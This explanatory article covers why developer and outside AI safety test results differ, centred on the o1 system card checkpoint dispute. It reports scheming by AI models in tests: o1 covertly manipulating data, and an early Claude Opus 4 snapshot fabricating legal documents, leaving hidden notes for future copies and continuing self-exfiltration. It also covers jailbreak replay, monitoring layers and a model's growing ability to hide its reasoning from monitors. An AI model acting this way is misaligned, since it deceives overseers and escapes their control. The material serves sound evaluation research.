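# Model configuration and AI safety test results: why developers and outside testers report different numbers

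## What exactly is tested when someone tests a model?

A safety test of a large language model (the kind of AI that generates text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) measures how often the system produces harmful content or refuses a request. The tester sends a set of prompts, scores the answers and reports a percentage. Companies test their own models before release. University groups, government institutes and specialist firms also run tests, some before release by agreement with the company and others afterwards with an ordinary account. Their figures for a model of the same name often differ. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because prompts reach the model through instructions, filters and settings that are seldom the same for two testers. For example, a dispute over OpenAI's o1 model was about which version the company had tested.

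The two most common measures are the refusal rate and the attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts that the system declines to answer, so a chatbot that turns down 90 of 100 requests for bomb-making instructions has a refusal rate of 90%. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts (also called jailbreaks, prompts built to get round a model's safety training) that get the system to produce prohibited content, so 30 successes in 200 attempts make 15%. Because a model should refuse harmful prompts but answer harmless ones, testers often run both sets. Developers report the results of a model's safety tests at release in a document called a system card, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

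A tested system's configuration is everything besides the test prompts that determines its answers. For example, "GPT-6 Astra through the API, with no system prompt, classifiers off and reasoning at maximum" describes most of a configuration, not just the model's name.

### One name, several models

"The model" usually means a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that convert input text into output text. A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. Developers save many checkpoints, and further training produces a different one, often under the same product name. The released model is the checkpoint that the company serves to users on a given date.

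The date of a test matters because one model name can cover several checkpoints. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version running in Codex, its coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, labels the two versions by month. It also gives scores for three successive versions of an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant. On difficult prompts about gore, the share of answers free of prohibited content was 60.4% for the original, 79.7% after the May update and 82.7% after the June one. Someone who wrote only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could honestly have reported any of these scores.

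Such updates can come within weeks of each other. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and added an appendix on them to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Fifteen days later, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to both models.

One checkpoint can also have two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for customers it has vetted. Within a single system card, the name Mythos 5.1 has three meanings. In the introduction it means the model with some safeguards relaxed, in the notes on method it means the model with no safeguards, and in the chapter on harmful requests, where Anthropic distinguishes the two names, it means the model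 on the API without a system prompt. Anthropic states each usage, but a reader who takes a single number from the document can easily miss which one applies.

### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question can reach the model through a consumer product, meaning an app or website for the public, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai. A consumer product has its own system prompt, filters, memory, tools and choice of model. The question can also reach the model through a study aid that another firm has built on the API, the programming interface developers use to send requests to a model. These requests usually don't include the consumer product's system prompt.

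A tester can reach a model through the developer's API, a reseller's API, the consumer product or downloaded weights, and this route is called the access path. A researcher who pays a broker such as OpenRouter to pass prompts on to many companies' models is using a reseller's API. One model name can have several access paths. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, both models are available in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through the API. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) shows the whole route as three layers (app, API and model), each with optional controls on the prompt and the answer.

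The first part of the configuration is the account. A consumer product ties each request to a user, whose age and record can change the answer. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults. OpenAI applies stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and it moves accounts that it rates as high-risk to a setting in which the model refuses more. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account could, in principle, trigger that setting and finish the test on a different configuration. On the API, the company deals with a developer and may know nothing about the person typing. Developers can attach a safety identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of a whole application. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards.

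A safety classifier may then screen the prompt. This separate model can also screen answers, and it can block either. OpenAI runs two classifiers in sequence on all conversations with GPT-6 Astra. A fast one picks out anything to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" sorts what it receives by type of threat and blocks the high-risk part. The student's question would almost certainly go to the slower one. OpenAI controls this step, including for API customers, though vetted researchers can apply for looser limits. For more everyday harms, OpenAI offers API developers general moderation as a separate service, as Steel and colleagues note, so those filters run only if the developer adds them.

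The model receives the question together with a system prompt, the instructions that the company or developer running the service places before the user's message. For example, shortly before Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic added a passage to claude.ai's system prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective. API users do not get that passage. The developer writes their system prompt or leaves it empty, and Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. Developers' instructions do not always take priority. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the company's models to put system messages above developers' messages, and developers' messages above users'.

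Users of a consumer product do not always choose which model answers them. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Smaller versions answered once a user reached a usage limit. Two people could therefore type the same prompt into "GPT-5" on the same afternoon and get answers from different models. The model can also depend on the user's plan. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users one new default model and Plus and Pro subscribers the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who use the API name the model they want.

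The reasoning setting controls whether, and for how long, a model works through a problem before it answers. One example is the effort slider that Plus and Pro subscribers received in the same update. API developers generally set the level in their own code, within the range that the company allows. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 only with reasoning enabled, both in claude.ai and on the API.

The model then answers or refuses. Refusals at this stage come from training, and they are the only protection present in every way of accessing a given checkpoint, including downloaded weights. Tools can also change the answer. In 2025, ChatGPT had web browsing on by default, while, according to OpenAI, many API requests did not use it. Memory of earlier chats is also a feature of the consumer product, and an API request includes no earlier conversation unless the developer adds it.

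The final checks apply to the answer. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check clears or blocks it. The safety reasoner also screens answers, and OpenAI uses it to restrict some assistance that the model's own training doesn't rule out. OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as one example. The student might therefore get help from a checkpoint with its classifiers off but a blocked answer from the same checkpoint in production.

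OpenAI also monitors Astra for misconduct by the model itself, such as destructive changes that the user never requested. This monitor covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, but not the Chat Completions API, another interface for developers. A model "tested through the API" may therefore have been tested with or without the monitor.

### What developers and outside testers typically use

| Field | Developer's system card | Outside tester |
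|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and date | Final checkpoint before release | Whatever the service runs on the day, or a pre-release candidate |
| Access path | Internal access or the developer's own API | Public API, a reseller's API or the consumer product |
| System prompt | None, or a near-final version of the product's | None on the API; the company's own in the product |
| Classifiers | Off in most tests of harmful content | On, unless the developer turns them off for the tester |
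| Reasoning setting | The developer's choice, often the lowest or the highest | Usually the service's default |
| Tools and memory | Stand-alone conversations; tools in tests of agents | Usually none on the API; the product's own tools and a fresh account in the app |

The two system cards from September 2026 largely fit the middle column. Anthropic tested final checkpoints unless it stated otherwise. It ran its harmful-request tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, once on the API with no system prompt and once on claude.ai with a near-final one. OpenAI ran its main content and jailbreak tests on Astra without system-level safeguards, and its deception tests without the standard developer prompt used in all its own products. There were exceptions: OpenAI left the protections for minors on when it tested for them, and Anthropic left Fable's cybersecurity safeguards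 on when it tested how well they resist attack.

There is no common rule for which reasoning setting to use in testing. OpenAI reports several of Astra's alignment results at maximum effort, but a month earlier it had run GPT-5.6's safety tests at the lowest setting because, it said, that setting covers the vast majority of use.

The "API" column in Anthropic's tables describes the model without production safeguards, but paying API customers get the model with them. An outside tester who uses an ordinary API account and sends no system prompt is therefore not reproducing Anthropic's test, because the production safeguards are still active.

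The right-hand column is less precise because outside testers vary. Those who work with a developer before release can get configurations that are unavailable to customers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants: one with the biological classifiers disabled, an unreleased one with no biological safeguards, and others with full production safeguards. SecureBio says these variants share one underlying checkpoint. It got access on October 26, received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. For Astra's jailbreak testing, OpenAI gave four private firms a special API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a prompt. An academic group with a new account has none of this access and tests what the public gets.

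Developers make configuration mistakes too. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of what it called a misconfiguration in the earlier runs.

Figures can also differ for reasons other than configuration, namely the strength of the attacks and the rule for grading answers. Attack strength depends on how sophisticated the prompts are and how many attempts the attacker gets. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it withstands all *n* of the attacker's attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails 2% of the time on a single attempt will therefore fail at least once in 15 attempts about 26% of the time. Grading rules differ too. Anthropic marked down answers that discouraged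 drug use but included procedural detail, whereas Steel and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the answer at least 4 out of 5 both for being convincing and for being specific. A partly helpful answer could therefore fail Anthropic's test but count as an unsuccessful attack in Steel and colleagues' test. Companies also change their own graders and prompts, and OpenAI advises against directly comparing its latest scores with those in its earlier system cards. Readers can attribute a gap between two tests to configuration only if both tests used the same prompts, number of attempts and grading rule.

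## Which version of o1 did OpenAI's system card describe?

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024. It replaced o1-preview, an early version public since September. The system card released with o1 reported results for "o1" throughout. Two weeks later, OpenAI added a note explaining that those results came from two checkpoints, only one of which it had released.

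### The release and the complaints

In the original *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) warned that figures for the model in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. Thirteen pages later, a single sentence described the o1 in the dangerous-capability tests as "a near-final, post-mitigation model". These tests, which OpenAI calls preparedness evaluations, cover hacking, persuasion, autonomous action and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses them to decide whether it may release a model. "Post-mitigation" means the model has had its safety training, and OpenAI also tests a "pre-mitigation" research version without it. The tables and charts mostly used just "o1".

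This version of o1 often did worse than o1-preview. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 13% of the college-level challenges and o1-preview solved 25%. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions for AI agents, o1-preview with ten attempts won at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions, 13 percentage points more than o1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the two scored almost the same, with 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1.

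*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces much of the argument, which began on social media. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, wrote that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that the company had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version. In another thread, Roon wrote that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". When someone asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card, Roon said that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't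 dangerous, not to show off what it could do. Roon was "not entirely sure" why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had already drafted a review of the card when he learned this. In the draft he refused to believe the low scores, because METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, had found o1 to be a large improvement, while OpenAI's charts showed almost none. He had blamed poor elicitation, meaning that the testers had failed to get the model's best performance. The earlier checkpoint explained the scores more simply, but he saw it as a more serious problem. Companies test a model before release to find out whether that model is dangerous, and he argued that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under the released model's name. He also wanted to know about o1 pro, a version launched alongside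 o1 that uses more computing on each question.

Mowshowitz sent OpenAI his draft on December 11 and asked which parts of the card reflected the released o1 or o1 pro. He had no substantive reply by the afternoon of December 13.

He wrongly assumed from METR's strong results that METR had tested the final o1. A METR evaluator replied to his post that OpenAI had provided an earlier checkpoint, which was neither the released o1 nor o1 pro. This was easy to check because, as the evaluator pointed out, OpenAI had written in the card that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1".

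The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, the two governments' testing bodies, also tested an early version of o1. In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that this version lacked the full set of mitigations planned for the public one and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They wrote that a version better optimized for tools might do better on many of their tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. The institutes stated these limits clearly, but their list of evaluated models describes the subject as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". Someone who read only that entry would conclude that they had tested the public model.

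### The note of December 19

Before OpenAI clarified the card, it changed the model again. On December 17, in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*, OpenAI (2024) announced o1-2024-12-17 for the API. It was "a new post-trained version" of the o1 that had gone into ChatGPT two weeks earlier, and ChatGPT was to get it soon. (Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and it includes safety training.)

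Two days later, a section on the scope of testing appeared in the web version of the system card. In it, OpenAI (2024) named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and divided the tests between them:

| Part of the card | Checkpoint, according to the note |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, including refusals and jailbreaks | o1-dec5-release |
| Chain-of-thought safety | o1-dec5-release |
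| Multilingual performance | o1-dec5-release |
| External red teaming | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Preparedness evaluations | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

In external red teaming, outside experts try to make the model misbehave. The chain of thought is the reasoning that o1 writes before its answer. According to a footnote, the card does not cover the improved o1 of December 17 or any later update. The card also has no results for o1 pro. Developers were already receiving a model that the card did not describe when OpenAI explained which models it covered.

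The division is less clear-cut than the note suggests. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI writes that red teamers had "various snapshots" of o1 from October to early December, at different stages of training, so one label probably covers several checkpoints. An appendix with transcripts from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, uses another name, o1-redteam.

It is harder to tell which version the chain-of-thought tests used. OpenAI had another model monitor 102,443 answers and their reasoning for signs of deception. The note lists o1-dec5-release for this work, but the section itself describes the answers as o1-preview's. The same sentence, with the same total, appears in the card for o1-preview that OpenAI (2024) published in September, but the monitor flagged 811 answers in September's card and 180 in December's. OpenAI may have generated new answers with o1 and left the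 old sentence in place, or it may have changed how the monitor classified the old answers, but the card doesn't contain enough information to tell. OpenAI stated that it reused o1-preview's results for a related check of the reasoning summaries that ChatGPT shows to users, because o1 used the same summarizing model.

### The refusal and jailbreak scores

Mowshowitz had extended Roon's explanation to the whole card. When he saw that o1 was no better than o1-preview at refusing difficult harmful requests, he concluded that OpenAI had used a different checkpoint for that test too. If the note is correct, he was wrong, and these scores came from the model that went into ChatGPT on December 5.

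On OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 93.4% of o1-preview's. Most categories in the set show little or no decline, but for requests about non-violent crime, the share of safe answers fell from 96.1% for o1-preview to 86.6% for o1. An unfinished checkpoint cannot explain that drop, because OpenAI ran the test on o1-dec5-release, the finished version. The drop is hard to reconcile with Roon's remark that the released o1 was better in every meaningful way, unless safety scores are not counted as meaningful.

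The jailbreak results are more complicated because OpenAI changed one of them. The card reports four jailbreak tests. Production jailbreaks are attacks OpenAI found in real ChatGPT traffic, augmented examples apply publicly known jailbreaks to its standard harmful requests, and human-sourced jailbreaks come from red teamers. The fourth test, StrongREJECT, is an academic benchmark of common attacks. OpenAI scored it by measuring how safe the model's answers were against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best on each harmful prompt, so a model that resists most techniques can still score badly if a few reliably get through. In every row, 1.00 is a perfect score.

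| Jailbreak test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Augmented examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| StrongREJECT, original PDF | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| StrongREJECT, current web page | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Mowshowitz wrote that the tested checkpoint showed "substantial backsliding" on StrongREJECT and hoped that the real o1 had reversed it. He read the table correctly. In the PDF, o1 scores 0.72, 12 points below o1-preview's 0.84, which matches the September card. The web page now has the same score for o1 but a lower one for o1-preview, which puts o1 six points ahead, so someone who reads it today may think that Mowshowitz misread the table.

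OpenAI gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. It may have retested o1-preview or corrected an error. A complete retest seems less likely, since o1-preview's other three jailbreak scores are identical in both versions. On this benchmark, o1 did worse than o1-preview in one version of the card but not in the other. In both versions, o1 did far better than GPT-4o and worse than o1-mini, the smaller and faster model in the family.

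The web page was also edited at least once after the scope note. Its reference list includes a paper that OpenAI accessed on December 21, yet the date at the top of the page is still December 5. Anyone who quotes a figure from the o1 card should therefore say which copy of the card it came from, as well as which checkpoint it describes.

### The dangerous-capability tests

For the preparedness tests, the note confirms Mowshowitz's complaint. OpenAI had rated the danger of o1 from tests on a checkpoint that it did not release. OpenAI defends this by saying that the base model, the network after its initial training on text, stayed the same. It describes the later changes as "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions, and it determined that the earlier results still applied.

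This argument is reasonable for tests of knowledge. In one preparedness test, o1 correctly answered 59% of 350 multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments. A little more training in how to format answers is unlikely to increase a model's knowledge of virology.

Agent tasks are different because the model works in a cycle. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. If the command is in the wrong format, the program can't run it, even if the idea behind it was good. The agent in OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests could use up to 60 rounds of tool use in one attempt. Suppose that every round is needed, that a formatting error in any of them ruins the attempt, and that errors are independent. A model that gets the format right 98% of the time would complete all 60 rounds in about 30% of attempts (0.98^60). At 99.5%, it would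 do so in about 74%. Real agents can often recover from an error, so the true effect is smaller, but a slight improvement in following instructions can still raise the final score substantially.

OpenAI wrote that o1 did worse than o1-preview on the hacking challenges "largely due to better instruction-following of o1-preview". According to the December 19 note, instruction following improved between the near-final checkpoint and the release. If both statements are true, the released o1 should have scored higher on these challenges than the card shows.

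Three months earlier, OpenAI's September card had reported preparedness results for a near-final o1-preview and, in a few places, for the final version too. The final version's score was higher on SWE-bench Verified (41.4%, up from 28.4%), high-school hacking challenges (43.0%, up from 26.7%) and professional ones (7.3%, up from 2.5%), while the college-level score stayed at zero. The card described these gains overall as "slight further improvements", but called them nontrivial where it reported the individual scores. OpenAI did not change the model's risk classification.

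This history also helps explain why o1 looked like a step backward in December. In the later card's persuasion section, OpenAI noted that its o1-preview results now came from the final, deployed checkpoint, not the near-final one. The card's SWE-bench score for o1-preview, 41.3%, suggests the same change there, since it is close to the final o1-preview's 41.4% and far from the near-final version's 28.4%. At least on some tests, then, OpenAI was comparing a near-final o1 with the final o1-preview. Between the near-final versions, o1 leads on SWE-bench by 40.9% to 28.4%.

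OpenAI never published preparedness scores for o1-dec5-release, so the closest evidence of how much it improved on the near-final checkpoint comes from the December 17 version. OpenAI reported that version at 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, eight points above the checkpoint. The announcement gives o1-preview the same 41.3% as the system card, which suggests a similar test, but it doesn't describe the agent software, and some of the gain may have come after December 5. The extra training also did not raise every score. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o1-dec5-release scored 47% in the card and the December 17 version scored 42.6% in the announcement, while o1-preview scored 42% in both.

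The outside tests raise a similar problem, because testers can work around some of a checkpoint's faults but can't tell from its scores how the repaired model would have done. METR estimated that about 70% of its agent's failures were spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Mowshowitz expected these to be very easy to fix. The METR evaluator was more cautious, explaining that the category was broad and that a small amount of work had fixed perhaps half of such problems with earlier models. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. With this help, the early o1 solved 45% of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's tasks for technical non-experts, it scored 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model.

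Better instruction following could also change results on tests that don't measure skill. Apollo tested whether o1 would scheme, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. The model secretly manipulated data in 19% of cases when the developer's prompt told it to achieve its goal at all costs, and in 6% of cases without that instruction. A checkpoint that follows such prompts more closely might scheme more often, or it might obey the user's real wishes more often. Tests of the near-final checkpoint alone cannot establish which would happen.

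OpenAI took other precautions against underestimating o1. It ran many of the tests on the pre-mitigation model, which lacks the safety training that can lower scores by causing refusals, and used special prompts and agent software to draw out more ability. It gave the released model the same risk ratings as the pre-mitigation one "to err on the side of caution". But the pre-mitigation o1 also scored ten points below o1-preview on MLE-bench, so its results were not an upper limit on what the o1 family could do. OpenAI itself described the results as a lower bound on risk. Mowshowitz replied that someone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. The METR evaluator took up this point and suggested that testers should have some advantage over ordinary users.

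Releasing o1 was probably still the right decision. OpenAI rated it medium for persuasion and weapons, and low for hacking and autonomy. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, only a rating of high or above would have blocked the release, so a better hacking score would have had to raise the hacking rating by two levels. Mowshowitz thought another medium rating was quite possible but a high one would be a surprise. He was more worried that a later, high-risk model would be rated medium because OpenAI had tested a weaker checkpoint. OpenAI could have addressed much of this concern by rerunning the hacking challenges, of which there were only a little over a hundred, on o1-dec5-release.

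## Do results from an earlier checkpoint hold for the released model?

A result from an earlier checkpoint sometimes holds for the released model, but readers can't tell from that result alone. Training between the test and the release can remove a dangerous behavior, leave it in place or make it worse. OpenAI argued that o1's last round of training was too minor to change its risk ratings, but published no scores that would let anyone check. Developers have since become clearer about which checkpoint they tested, but they still rarely publish comparisons of earlier checkpoints with released models. One of the few, for Claude Opus 4, came from an outside tester.

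### Why testing starts before training ends

Outside testers need days or weeks with a model, and developers often keep training it until shortly before release. METR evaluated o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI's April 2025 system card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days, with a readable chain of thought for two of them. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) could not complete its agent-based tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A developer that gave testers only the final checkpoint would have to delay the release or accept shallower tests.

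Early testing also leaves time to act on the results. While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested many snapshots, its word for checkpoints, and its specialists reported problems to the fine-tuning team. By testing interim checkpoints of Astra, OpenAI found a flaw in one of its own tests. In that test, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some checkpoints worked out the number from a variable name that contained "single_true", and OpenAI is now retiring the test. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report on o3, METR argued that testing a fully trained model supports only limited assurances and that testing during development may also be important.

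Most late changes to a model come from post-training, which affects how the model behaves more than what it knows. Training on examples of refusals makes harmful answers rarer. Training a model to follow instructions more closely can make harmful answers more common when the instructions are harmful, and training it to stop refusing harmless requests may also make it less likely to refuse some harmful ones.

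OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, Astra became better at following instructions to write its chain of thought in an unnatural way, such as alternating capital and small letters. A model that can do this may also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. A tester with an early checkpoint would therefore have underestimated the problem. In chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the finished model followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

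The scores of older models used for comparison can also change. In the o1 card, GPT-4o scored 0.22 on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test and o1-mini scored 0.83. Eight weeks later, in the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) reported 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for o1-mini. It explained that comparison scores came from the latest version of each model, and that it had trained GPT-4o to rank instructions by their source since the o1 card. That training might explain GPT-4o's higher score. OpenAI did not explain o1-mini's lower score alongside the results, and a change in the test could have caused both differences.

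### What developers have disclosed since o1

o3-mini came out on January 31, 2025, six weeks after OpenAI had clarified the o1 card. This time, OpenAI named two checkpoints from the start, o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint and the launched o3-mini. It used the near-final one for external red teaming and for two human evaluations of persuasion, and the launched one for everything else. For o1, all the preparedness results had come from the near-final checkpoint.

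The exceptions were all tests that depend on people's time. A company can rerun automated prompts cheaply, but repeating a human study means recruiting people again. OpenAI kept the older results for the same reason it gave for o1, and again gave no measurement to support that reason. When red teamers compared anonymous answers from o1 and the near-final o3-mini, they judged o3-mini safer about half the time, so a small shift in late training could have put either model ahead.

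OpenAI's April card for o3 and o4-mini was less exact. Outside assessors received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, and METR's results came from earlier checkpoints. Red teamers tried to get unsafe answers about images from several checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI pooled their ratings, so those scores don't describe any single version. The UK institute also received an early version of the safeguards, so its findings about them could go out of date even if the weights stayed the same.

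By 2026, OpenAI was issuing more documents for each model. It published a preview card for GPT-5.6 and promised an updated card for the general release. When it changed the models in ChatGPT that August, it assessed the update separately, decided that the existing safeguards were still appropriate, and reported new scores. A separate document for each update makes readers less likely to attribute old scores to a new model.

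Disclosure about outside tests is still brief. OpenAI describes the Astra that Apollo tested as a "near-final, representative version", but doesn't explain in its summary how anyone established this. Apollo put little weight on the low rates of misbehavior it found, because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test and the testing window was short.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic already reported the final model's results unless it stated otherwise, though the card contains an important exception.

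### Claude Opus 4 before and after its repairs

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. In its tests, Apollo gives a model a goal and puts it in a situation where scheming would help achieve it. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, publicly or inside the company.

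Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. The early snapshots were extremely willing to obey harmful system prompts. When instructed to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, for example, they placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulated market. In another test, they almost always complied with instructions to run deceptive apps, such as a medical adviser that sells sham treatments. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the data but did not think the omission was the only cause, and it made several other changes to the training. In the deceptive-app test, the final Opus 4 complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

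Anthropic made some fixes too late to have much effect on the released model. For example, when a scenario led Opus 4 to conclude that it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Ordinary training did little to discourage this. Anthropic added specific training against it late, and the released model still largely behaved the same way.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It inferred from its own tests of similar scenarios that the model was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* later compared the earlier and final versions directly on seven tasks, with and without strong pressure in the prompt. Under strong pressure, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal and said that nothing else mattered. Without pressure,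 Apollo only stated the goal, and in one task it gave no goal at all.

| Condition | Tasks with less scheming in the released model | Tasks with more | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure | 4 | 3 | Not significant |
| No pressure | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved, significant |

Anthropic's inference was only partly right. Without pressure, the released model schemed much less than the snapshot, though still more than any of the Claude Sonnet models. Apollo found no significant overall improvement when the model was under pressure.

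The pattern is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that the snapshot's obedience to harmful system prompts largely explained Apollo's findings. If it did, the repairs should have helped most where the prompt was most forceful, but they didn't. One possible reason is that Apollo's goals were often harmless in themselves. A prompt to promote renewable energy at any cost doesn't resemble a request to run a fraudulent clinic, so training a model not to obey the second may have little effect on how it responds to the first.

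Apollo Research remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It did not know at the time how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards would be used with it. It now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment, partly because some readers misunderstood the original warning after the system card came out.

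For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used its early results more cautiously. It tested several snapshots of each model, including "helpful-only" versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. Some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy. The report that Anthropic's leadership and board received before the release decision included the scores from every snapshot. This makes it hard to miss a capability just because one checkpoint is weak, which was Mowshowitz's worry about o1. The method works less well for behavior, where the cautious choice would be to use the worst score from any snapshot. For Opus 4, that score would have reflected faults that Anthropic had already fixed.

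### The o3 preview and the released o3

Capability scores can also fall before release. In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to test an unreleased version of o3. The nonprofit runs ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

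The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse on the same puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning and 53% at medium. At medium, the model failed to return seven of the 100 answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, but it would have reached only 60% even with all seven correct. At high, it returned 37 answers, 82% of them correct, which is close to the preview's score. However, the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

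Late training alone can't explain the drop. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, but ARC Prize lists several other differences. The preview had far more computing power available for each task than the released model. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on the benchmark. It also added image input to the released model and tuned it for chat and other product uses.

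A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed in December that o3 solved more than 25% of them, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The methodology notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggest that OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model or more computing. OpenAI also tested on a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. Any of these differences could produce a gap without a change of checkpoint, although TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version.

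If a preview is stronger than the released model, testing it for dangerous capabilities would make the developer too cautious rather than too lax. Customers who expected the advertised performance had more reason to complain. ARC Prize handled this well. On the day of the release, it added a notice to the top of the December post saying that the public o3 was not the model it had tested.

### Replayed jailbreaks

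A jailbreak test can be out of date even when it uses the final checkpoint, because the attacks may have been written against an older one. For o1-preview, human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions, and OpenAI then replayed them on the later model. Replaying old attacks tends to understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker would adapt the prompts to the released model.

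Suppose 50 of a tester's 1,000 candidate prompts work on the early checkpoint and 50 work on the final one, but only 20 work on both. The two checkpoints are equally vulnerable to the full set. But if the tester replays only the 50 that worked on the early checkpoint, 20 succeed on the final one, and the attack success rate appears to fall from 100% to 40%. An attacker who tried all 1,000 again would still find 50 that work. The replay understates the final checkpoint's vulnerability even more if the developer has trained the model on the old attacks.

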